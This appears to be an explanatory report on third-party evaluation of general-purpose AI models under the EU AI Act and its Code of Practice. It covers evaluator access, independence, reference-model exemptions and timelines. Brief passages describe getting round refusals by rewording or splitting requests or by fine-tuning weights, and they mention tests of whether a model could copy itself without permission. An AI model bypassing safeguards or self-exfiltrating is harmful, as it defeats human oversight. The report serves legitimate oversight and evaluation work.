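# Third-party evaluation of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: access for evaluators and protection of trade secrets

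## Which rules apply, to whom, and since when?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A smaller part concerns the general-purpose AI models inside many of those products. That part, or the voluntary code of practice that goes with it, can lead to outside testing of a company's models. Testers can find more problems when they can see more of a model, but the developer's source code, trained parameters and training methods are often trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

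### Models, providers and systemic risk

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission added one in its guidelines. According to the *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a large dataset takes about this much computation. The threshold is only indicative, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

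The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply wherever the provider has its headquarters and whether or not it charges for the model. Providers can be individuals and public authorities as well as companies, according to the full wording of Article 3(3) reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A provider can place a model on the market through an API (a programming interface through which other software sends requests to the model), a download, a cloud service or a feature inside an app. According to the questions and answers of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, even purely internal use can count if the company needs the model to serve customers in the Union or if the use affects the rights of people there. The Act does not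 cover models that exist solely for scientific research. A company that fine-tunes another company's model is usually not subject to the provider rules either. As a rough test, the Commission considers it a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

Most of the rules on outside testing apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models, which the law treats as capable of harm on a scale that affects the whole Union market. The European Commission lists examples of these risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

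A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Designation exists because computation is a crude measure, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods change.

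The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation used to train a model before a large training run begins, and to include the computation they spent on generating synthetic training data unless that data is public. Once a provider knows that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. A provider generally cannot avoid this classification by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view safeguards may make a systemic risk acceptable but do not remove it. Open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk.

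### What an evaluation is, and why access matters

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or makes possible for other people. For example, to test whether a model helps novices plan a cyberattack, evaluators can recruit people with no security training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and ask everyone to plan a break-in to the same practice network. The difference between the two groups' results estimates how much the model helps. Many evaluations need no human subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that runs a website on the Act, also lists standard benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and proxy tests for restricted material.

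Suppose the evaluators can use only the public chat window. The novices ask for help with the break-in, the model refuses, and the two groups score the same. This result shows how the product responds to ordinary users, who will meet the same refusal, but it is a poor guide to the model's abilities. The developer has trained the model to refuse, on top of whatever it can do, and an attacker may get round the refusal by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Someone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) may be able to remove the refusal entirely through further training.

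Deeper access closes parts of this gap. Evaluators can see the ability directly if they have a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Through an API, they can run the same task thousands of times and connect the model to hacking tools, which may reveal an attack that works only occasionally. With the weights, they can train the model further on the task or examine its internal activity while it answers. How much each kind of access adds depends on the model and the risk, and the public product may be the right thing to examine in a test of the safeguards themselves. But testers will underestimate a model if they fail to draw out its full ability, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. Companies that sign the code of practice must leave a safety margin for it when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

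### Four layers of rules

The AI Act ranks highest among these rules. As an EU regulation, it binds every provider directly, without national legislation. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), or "the Implementing Regulation", ranks below the Act. It is also binding law, but the Commission adopted it under powers granted by Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, so it can only fill in detail and cannot contradict the Act. It covers how the Commission carries out evaluations, including how it chooses outside experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

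The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which contain the 10^23 figure and the one-third test, are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers would still be unwise to ignore the guidelines, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

Finally, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted with companies, academics and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, is for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that sign the Code (signatories) take on its commitments and can point to them as evidence that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign have the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission has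 assessed the Code as adequate and says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

Even for signatories, the Code gives less legal protection than a European harmonised standard would. Article 55, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, grants providers that follow such a standard a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Signatories can rely on the Code, but it carries no such presumption, so the Commission can still find that they have fallen short of the Act.

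Of the four, the Code covers independent evaluators most fully but has the least legal force, except perhaps for the guidelines, which impose no commitments.

### The timetable

- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin.
- **10 August 2026:** the Implementing Regulation enters into force.
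- **2 August 2027:** providers must have brought models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

In the year between the second and third dates, providers had duties but faced no penalties. The Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Office used what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and still does, to receive information from providers and discuss their practices with them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Those powers include requesting access to a model, fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and having a model withdrawn from the market.

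The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation on 20 July 2026 and published it the next day. It took effect twenty days after publication, on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page gives the same date. In the eight days before that, the Commission could already demand access to a model, but its detailed rules for doing so were not yet in force.

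The 2027 deadline can also cover newer releases. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as one model, whatever their marketing names. If a company put a model on the EU market in May 2025, trained it further, and released the result under a new name in December 2026, the Commission would still treat it as the May 2025 model, and the company would have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission accepts that a current release may fall within the transitional period, and that finding out may require non-public details of the training process. Outside researchers will therefore often be unable to tell which deadline applies to a model.

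### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. It is best known for delaying the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. These now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems such as those used in recruitment, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for those built into products such as medical devices. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

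The Omnibus did not change the core rules on general-purpose AI models. None of its 43 amendments to the Act alters Articles 51 to 55 (classification and duties), Article 78 (confidentiality), Articles 88 to 94 (supervision of model providers), Article 101 (fines on model providers) or Article 111(3) (older models). Commentary on these articles from before July 2026 is therefore still reliable on their wording, but not on the detail that the Implementing Regulation has since added.

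The amendment did change one article in the chapter on general-purpose models. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code of practice through an implementing act, the same kind of legal instrument as the Implementing Regulation. Now the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. In that assessment, it takes "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The lawmakers' reason, in recital 41, was that codes have "limited legal effect". That is a fair description of the Code today, but the amendment also removed one way its commitments on outside evaluators might have gained firmer legal standing.

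The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, in particular those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order access to an AI system, inspect business premises and appoint independent external experts and auditors. These powers do not cover the models themselves, so the Office can examine a chatbot and its underlying model under two separate sets of rules. An expert whom the Office appoints to examine the chatbot is not automatically an appointed expert under Article 92.

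### The three routes to a model

Outsiders can reach a general-purpose model by three routes under these texts.

| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | When the test happens | Which text governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluators | The provider | Before release | The Code, Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5 (signatories only) |
| Researchers with access to a released model | The provider, using criteria that it publishes | After release | The Code, Safety and Security chapter, Measure 3.5 (signatories only) |
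| Appointed experts | The Commission | When the AI Office decides to evaluate a model | Article 92 of the Act and the Implementing Regulation (binding law) |

The routes differ in depth of access as well as legal force. On the third route, Article 2(2) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows a request to cover not only an API but also source code, model weights, hosting infrastructure, and tools to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. The request can also cover every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. That list does not apply to the first two routes, where an evaluator's access depends on the Code's terms and how the provider implements them.

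## Does the Act itself require outside testing?

The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but no article requires them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to use them comes from the Code, which providers can decline to sign. A provider that declines might not be able to satisfy the Commission with internal tests alone.

### The wording of the Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. These duties are legally binding, but the provision does not specify who must run the tests. The provider's other duties under Article 55(1) are to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious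 incidents and keep the model secure, and none of them requires an outside tester.

Two supporting texts do mention external testing. Under Recital 114, as worded on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should perform the necessary evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and should test it adversarially, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Even if Recital 114 were binding, it would let providers choose between internal and external testing.

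The other text, Annex XI of the Act, lists the technical documentation that a provider must keep. For models with systemic risk, this includes a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", but only "where applicable". The annex is binding, unlike the recital, but it requires providers only to describe testing. A provider would have to describe its arrangement whether it hired an outside red team (a group that plays the part of an attacker) or used only its own staff.

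The Act does not require providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk to evaluate them. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The technical documentation must cover the testing process and the results of any evaluation, so lawmakers evidently expected some testing, but they set no minimum. The section of Annex XI on evaluation strategies and results applies only to models with systemic risk.

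An ordinary model could still face a serious evaluation in two ways. According to the European Commission, a company with no systemic-risk model can voluntarily sign the Code's safety chapter and specify which of its models the chapter will cover. The Commission can also evaluate an ordinary model itself under Article 92 if it lacks the information it needs to check compliance.

### How the duty lost its independent experts

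The Commission's original proposal for the Act had no article on foundation models, the term negotiators then used for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament added one in its negotiating position, which it adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

The European Parliament's new Article 28b would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through appropriate methods "such as with the involvement of independent experts". It would also have required them to assess qualities including a model's performance, safety and cybersecurity through methods such as "model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". Both phrases were in the article itself, not in a recital, and applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones.

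But even this version probably did not make outside experts compulsory, because "such as" introduces an example. The law firm Sidley read it the same way in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), which says that providers "may seek to rely on independent experts". A provider that used none would have had to defend its choice of method, but would not automatically have broken the rule.

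The Parliament, the Commission and the member states negotiated the final text that autumn. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports that in early October the Commission verbally suggested dividing foundation models into two tiers and considering evaluation or third-party audits for the upper one. The exact terms are uncertain because Open Future relied on a newsletter quoting a press report. According to Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers after a meeting on 24 October, and the Parliament gave up its plan to regulate all foundation models alike.

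In early November, Spain, which held the presidency of the Council (the body that represents the member states), circulated a more detailed proposal. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) says it provided for adversarial evaluation of "high-impact" models by "internal or qualified external red teams". Recital 114 offers almost the same choice, so purely internal testing had been proposed as an option at least a month before the political deal in December.

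The dispute at this stage was mostly about whether to have binding rules for these models at all, and outside testing was a minor part of it. Google (2023) cautioned the negotiators against a multi-tier framework and questioned whether a model's size was a good guide to its risk. IAPP (2023), a privacy professionals' association, reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of tiered rules. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, called the three governments' position "mandatory self-regulation" and noted that the French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the compliance burden.

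One industry group, the French AI association Hub France IA (2024), addressed outside testing directly. In a statement on the draft Act, it objected that the plan for "vetted red-testers" was not clear enough to implement and that the draft had not dealt with intellectual property and business secrets. It also said the extra requirements would raise costs and delay market entry. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, instead wanted particularly strict requirements for the most capable models and an independent AI Office to act as a hub for evaluations.

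The final Act has the two tiers and a binding duty to evaluate models in the upper one, but the reference to independent testing is in a recital. The articles still give independent experts a different role. The Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they make up the scientific panel, but a provider does not have to hire any.

### How the Code brought outside testers back

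The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, went much further than the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes Sub-Measure 17.1, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The drafters suggested the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as testers, who could also review evidence that the provider had collected. The drafters argued that outside testing would make the assessment of risks and safeguards more accurate and give people outside the company some assurance.

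The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not provide for such audits, and raised two practical objections. First, it was unclear whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models. Second, testers would need to be experts at the frontier of the field, and they would learn a great deal about a developer's technology that they would have to keep confidential. The article also suggested that the Commission could turn the clause into law by approving the Code through an implementing act, which was a reasonable reading in 2024. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that option.

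The drafters rewrote the Code of Practice several times. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held workshops for providers and meetings with member states. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, contains 16 safety and security commitments, all for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

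Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) set out the principles behind their choices in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and some of these principles are in tension over outside testing. They wanted to encourage academics, civil society, government organisations and other third parties to help collect evidence about models. They also wanted measures that were not excessively burdensome, and they thought that a provider which achieved equal or better safety by a less burdensome method deserved recognition.

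The final text of July 2025 reflects both aims. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories commit to independent external evaluation before release. There are exceptions, including one for a model that is similarly safe or safer compared with one already assessed. The recitals to the safety chapter also retain the idea of recognising alternative methods.

Much of the argument for a demanding code is based on what companies were doing without one. CSET (2025), a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. It cited a report that found fewer than half of the companies reviewed had disclosed substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also warned that commercial interests could make companies less cautious when they set their own risk thresholds.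 These points concern the chapter as a whole, but they count against relying only on a company's own tests, since the company has a financial interest in the result.

The supply of evaluators is a more practical problem. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepted that the "ecosystem of external model evaluators is still developing" and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first. It said it would take this into account in enforcement, and that the AI Office might work on a common approach for evaluators. This helps providers that struggle to find a suitable evaluator, but it does not give providers general permission to do without one.

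### What signing the Code does

On 1 August 2025, the Commission published its opinion that the voluntary Code is adequate, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission plans to focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when setting fines.

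*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in the objectives of its safety chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore commission every outside evaluation the Code asks for and still breach Article 55, for example by failing to act on the findings. CSET mistakenly describes the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", which only harmonised standards provide.

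Signatories can also leave the Code at any time, according to the European Commission, and an updated version applies to them only if they sign it. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. If a future version included a stricter clause on outside evaluators, a provider that objected could decline to sign it, but would then need another way to show compliance.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, is published. In September 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) described the Code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop the standards. A year later, the Commission's page on the Code still presented it as the tool for showing compliance and mentioned no replacement standard, so the standards for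 these duties appear to be unfinished. If they are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it writes itself.

If a future standard required external evaluation, providers that followed it would have to use outside evaluators and would gain a presumption of conformity. If it covered model evaluation but let internal teams do all the work, a provider could gain the same presumption without outside testing. That provider would then have stronger legal protection than a signatory to the Code that had paid for independent tests.

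Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code of practice, although the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate. The outdated wording probably makes little difference, since the Commission already treated an adequacy assessment as sufficient in 2025, before the amendment.

### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI as a partial signatory. The page does not explain the difference. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller companies, for which the safety chapter may have no practical effect because they have no model with systemic risk.

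xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It announced this on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). It must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For outside testing, though, xAI is in the same position as a company that signed the whole Code, because all the commitments on evaluators are in the safety chapter.

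Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, the company said that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Neither objection is specific to external evaluation. Meta remains subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. The same would apply to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the list of signatories either.

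### Can a provider comply without any outside evaluator?

Whether Meta and other non-signatories must use outside testers depends on how the Commission and eventually the courts read Article 55. Both the wording and the drafting history favour the provider. The article mentions no outside tester, the recital offers internal testing as an alternative, and Annex XI allows for providers that have no external testing to describe. The negotiators had discussed third-party audits but left them out of the providers' duties.

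Article 55(2) adds to this case by allowing a provider to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". If the alternative had to contain every measure in the Code, this option would be meaningless and the voluntary Code would in effect be compulsory. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, seem to agree. They accept in its recitals that providers may achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means", and that more efficient methods of doing so deserve consideration for wider use.

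The main argument against the provider relies on the phrase "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a), which is a weak basis for a rule about who must do the testing. The argument is that if leading developers now routinely bring in independent evaluators, a company that uses only its own staff has fallen behind. The Code's recitals support a demanding reading, because signatories recognise there that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. But the Article uses the phrase to describe protocols and tools, and an internal team can use the same ones as an external team.

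A better argument starts from the purpose of the tests, which is to find and reduce systemic risks. A company's own team may share its blind spots or feel pressure to clear a model that the company wants to release. Internal testing might therefore fail to do what Article 55 requires in a particular case, however modern the tools. The words "as appropriate" in recital 114 fit this view, since they suggest that external testing will be the right choice for some models. The argument does not establish a general duty to use outside testers, because someone would have to show why internal testing was inadequate for a particular model and risk.

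A provider probably does not breach Article 55 merely by not using an outside evaluator. It must still persuade the Commission that its measures were adequate, and the Code is relevant to this even for companies that did not sign it. CSET calls the Code a useful signal of the depth and rigour the Commission might expect from them. The Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures and explain how these meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. The guidelines that set out this expectation are not binding, but the duty to demonstrate adequate means of compliance comes from Article 55 itself.

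Suppose a non-signatory has only its own staff test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks. In its gap analysis, the company would have to acknowledge that the Code calls for an independent evaluator and explain what it did instead. It could cite a testing team that does not answer to the managers responsible for the release, published protocols that others can repeat, or earlier outside tests of a very similar model. The Commission could reasonably accept this for a minor update, but it would have more reason to doubt it for a model with new and dangerous abilities, where there are no earlier results to compare.

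Avoiding outside evaluators may also bring more scrutiny from the regulator. The Commission has warned that it may send non-signatories more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because it will know less about how they comply. Under Article 92, it can conduct its own evaluation when the information it has gathered is insufficient. A provider that relied on internal tests could therefore still have its model examined by outside experts chosen by the Commission.

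## When must a signatory bring in an outside evaluator before release?

A company that has signed the Code must normally have an outside evaluator test a model with systemic risk before placing it on the EU market. This commitment, in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, comes on top of the tests that the company's own staff run. Under the text that Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory works through four steps:

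1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. For each risk, it may compare the model with another whose risk is acceptable. If the new model is similarly safe or safer, that risk needs no outside evaluation.
3. For every remaining risk, it looks for a qualified independent evaluator and has that evaluator test the model.
4. If an early search finds nobody, it can proceed without an outside evaluation, but must count the gap as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

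### A separate decision for each risk

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also assess any other systemic risks they identify, which might include threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. An exemption from outside evaluation for one risk does not extend to the others.

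A single evaluator can cover several risks if it has the expertise for each, but developers often use specialists. In a comparison of company practice, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5, including SecureBio, which tested for biological risks, and METR, which examined whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself without permission. The institute found some outside testing at all four signatories it covered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and no mention of any at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, none of which has signed. Existing habits probably explain this pattern more than the Code does, since the Code was then only four months old.

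A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, including the outside evaluation, before it places a model on the market. The lighter tests that companies run during development, many of them automated, need no outside evaluator. The Code also does not require outside testing before a company's own staff start using the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testing of GPT-5 ended after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company, whereas xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 ended before wide internal deployment. Appendix 3.5 allows either order, unless the internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

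A signatory may have to bring in an outside evaluator again after release. It must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change or event, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. If the cause is a planned upgrade, it must finish the assessment before releasing the upgrade. It must also repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. But it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so a new assessment does not always require a new outside evaluation.

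### The comparison with a safe reference model

The exemption for a similarly safe or safer model spares companies from commissioning new outside tests of a model that adds no risk. It depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions in Appendix 2.1.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. In the second case, the company must have found the model's risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It assumes the same for a competitor's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable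 grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass three tests in Appendix 2.2:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm in question.
- On all relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
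- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The comparison is between individual versions, so a good result for a chat-only version does not carry over to one that can also run code.

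The condition about older models is a weak point. A model that reached the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, and a successor that matches it can skip outside testing too. More than a year of public use without serious harm is some evidence that such a model is safe, but it is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which are the main concern here.

Risk could also build up over several releases if each is compared only with the one before. If each of five releases scores half a point above its predecessor, the last is 2.5 points above the original, although no single step looks significant. The Code does not explicitly forbid a company to use an exempted model as the next reference, but it requires any reference model released after the Code's publication to have completed the full assessment, and a model released without outside testing arguably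 has not. The safer course is to compare each release with the last model that outside evaluators tested.

### A worked example

Suppose a company compares a new model with its safe reference model on two benchmarks. The biology benchmark has a margin of error of 1 point.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62 | 62.5 | +0.5 |
| Cyber | 48 | 61 | +13 |

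On biology, the new model's lead is smaller than the margin of error, so the exemption may apply. The company would still have to show that a margin of 1 point is negligible on this benchmark. If each score could be off by 1 point, the new model's true score might be 63.5 and the reference model's 61, a gap of 2.5 points. The company could rerun the benchmark to reduce this uncertainty, or explain why even a 2.5-point gap would not materially increase the risk.

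The new model would also need to pass the other two tests and match the reference model on every other relevant benchmark. The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category, so a biology score alone is not enough.

The company cannot use the exemption for cyber risk. The 13-point difference is larger than any plausible margin of error, and an increase of more than a quarter is hard to describe as minor. The company must therefore look for an outside evaluator for cyber risk, even if it needs none for biology.

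The cyber result could also weaken the case for the biology exemption. If the model improved because it is better at operating software in general, it may also be better at using biological design tools. The company would know about that difference and would have to consider it under the third test, even though the biology scores barely changed.

### If the reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status when new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, for example after attackers use it in a serious incident. The company then has six months in which it must either find another suitable reference model for any model that relied on the comparison or complete everything the exemption had let it skip, including the outside evaluation.

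The six-month rule does not itself require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, but other commitments may require it to act sooner. A serious incident involving a similar model, including a reference model, is a reason to update the newer model's report within a reasonable time. If the company concludes that the newer model's risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards as necessary.

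### Who is qualified to evaluate?

An outside evaluator must meet all three of the Code's qualifications:

- significant expertise in the risk, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models;
- appropriate information security, both internal and external;
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs access to any.

The Code does not require evaluators to hold a licence or certificate. For evaluation teams in general, it suggests a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. These are only indications, but a company could use them to explain its choice of evaluator. A cybersecurity firm that has never tested AI models would probably not qualify alone, nor would a machine-learning laboratory with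 no knowledge of cyberattacks, but the two might qualify as a team.

The AI Office is trying to make judgements about evaluators' qualifications and independence more uniform. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which the Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on both. Experts from 19 organisations took part. Their feedback was generally positive, but participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October as its current views, which may change, so the scoring system is not binding.

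The proposal concerns evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly excluded the scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92.

### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

The Code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The signatory must also have no control over the evaluator's conclusions or recommendations. This requirement includes contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

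An evaluator can probably qualify even if the company it assesses pays it, although on a strict reading the payment would make it financially dependent and disqualify it. The reference to contractual safeguards suggests that the drafters expected evaluators to have contracts with the companies they assess. Some companies already pay for this work. The Future of Life Institute reports, for example, that Google DeepMind pays outside testers for their time.

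An evaluator can also accept a developer's fee without depending on it. If an evaluator earns €400,000 of its €5 million annual income from one developer, it could probably survive losing that client. If €2 million of that income came from the developer, the evaluator would have a strong reason to keep the client happy.

The Code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that other fields typically consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. The evaluator in the example would be below both figures at 8% and far above them at 40%. But there are so few frontier AI companies that a higher limit may be necessary. The paper also recommends that payment never depend on the results and that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the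 company they assess. A paid evaluator that follows these recommendations could reasonably claim to meet the Code's definition.

Operational dependence is harder to avoid. Every evaluator needs the developer's model, and the Code requires the company to supply access and other resources, so needing them for a test cannot disqualify an evaluator. This dependence still gives the company leverage, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that people who rely on industry resources face pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose future access, even if nobody censors their work. An evaluator that runs its whole research programme on one developer's free credits is more exposed to this pressure than one that needs the developer's help only for a single test.

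Personal ties can create similar pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a separate standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to the post, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to put pressure on evaluators. The Code's wording is broad enough to cover some of these problems, since a suitable conflict-of-interest policy should deal with a job offer made during an evaluation. But the Code does not specify what such a policy must contain, and disclosure cannot remove an evaluator's fear that it will get no more evaluations after a critical report.

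The definition may also fail to exclude evaluators who have a stake in the company but don't depend on it. Microsoft's AI red team was one of nine outside testers of GPT-5. Microsoft did not need OpenAI's permission to reach a conclusion, but as a major investor it stood to gain from OpenAI's success. Whether its red team could count as independent might depend on whether Microsoft is an "associate" of OpenAI, which the glossary does not define.

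The AI Office's description of its scoring proposal may be stricter, because it refers to freedom from the provider's financial, managerial or operational "influence", and a provider can influence an evaluator that does not depend on it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop, in January 2027, also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, though so far only as topics for discussion. That workshop is about evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access and so are at greater risk of becoming too close to it.

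### When the search for an evaluator fails

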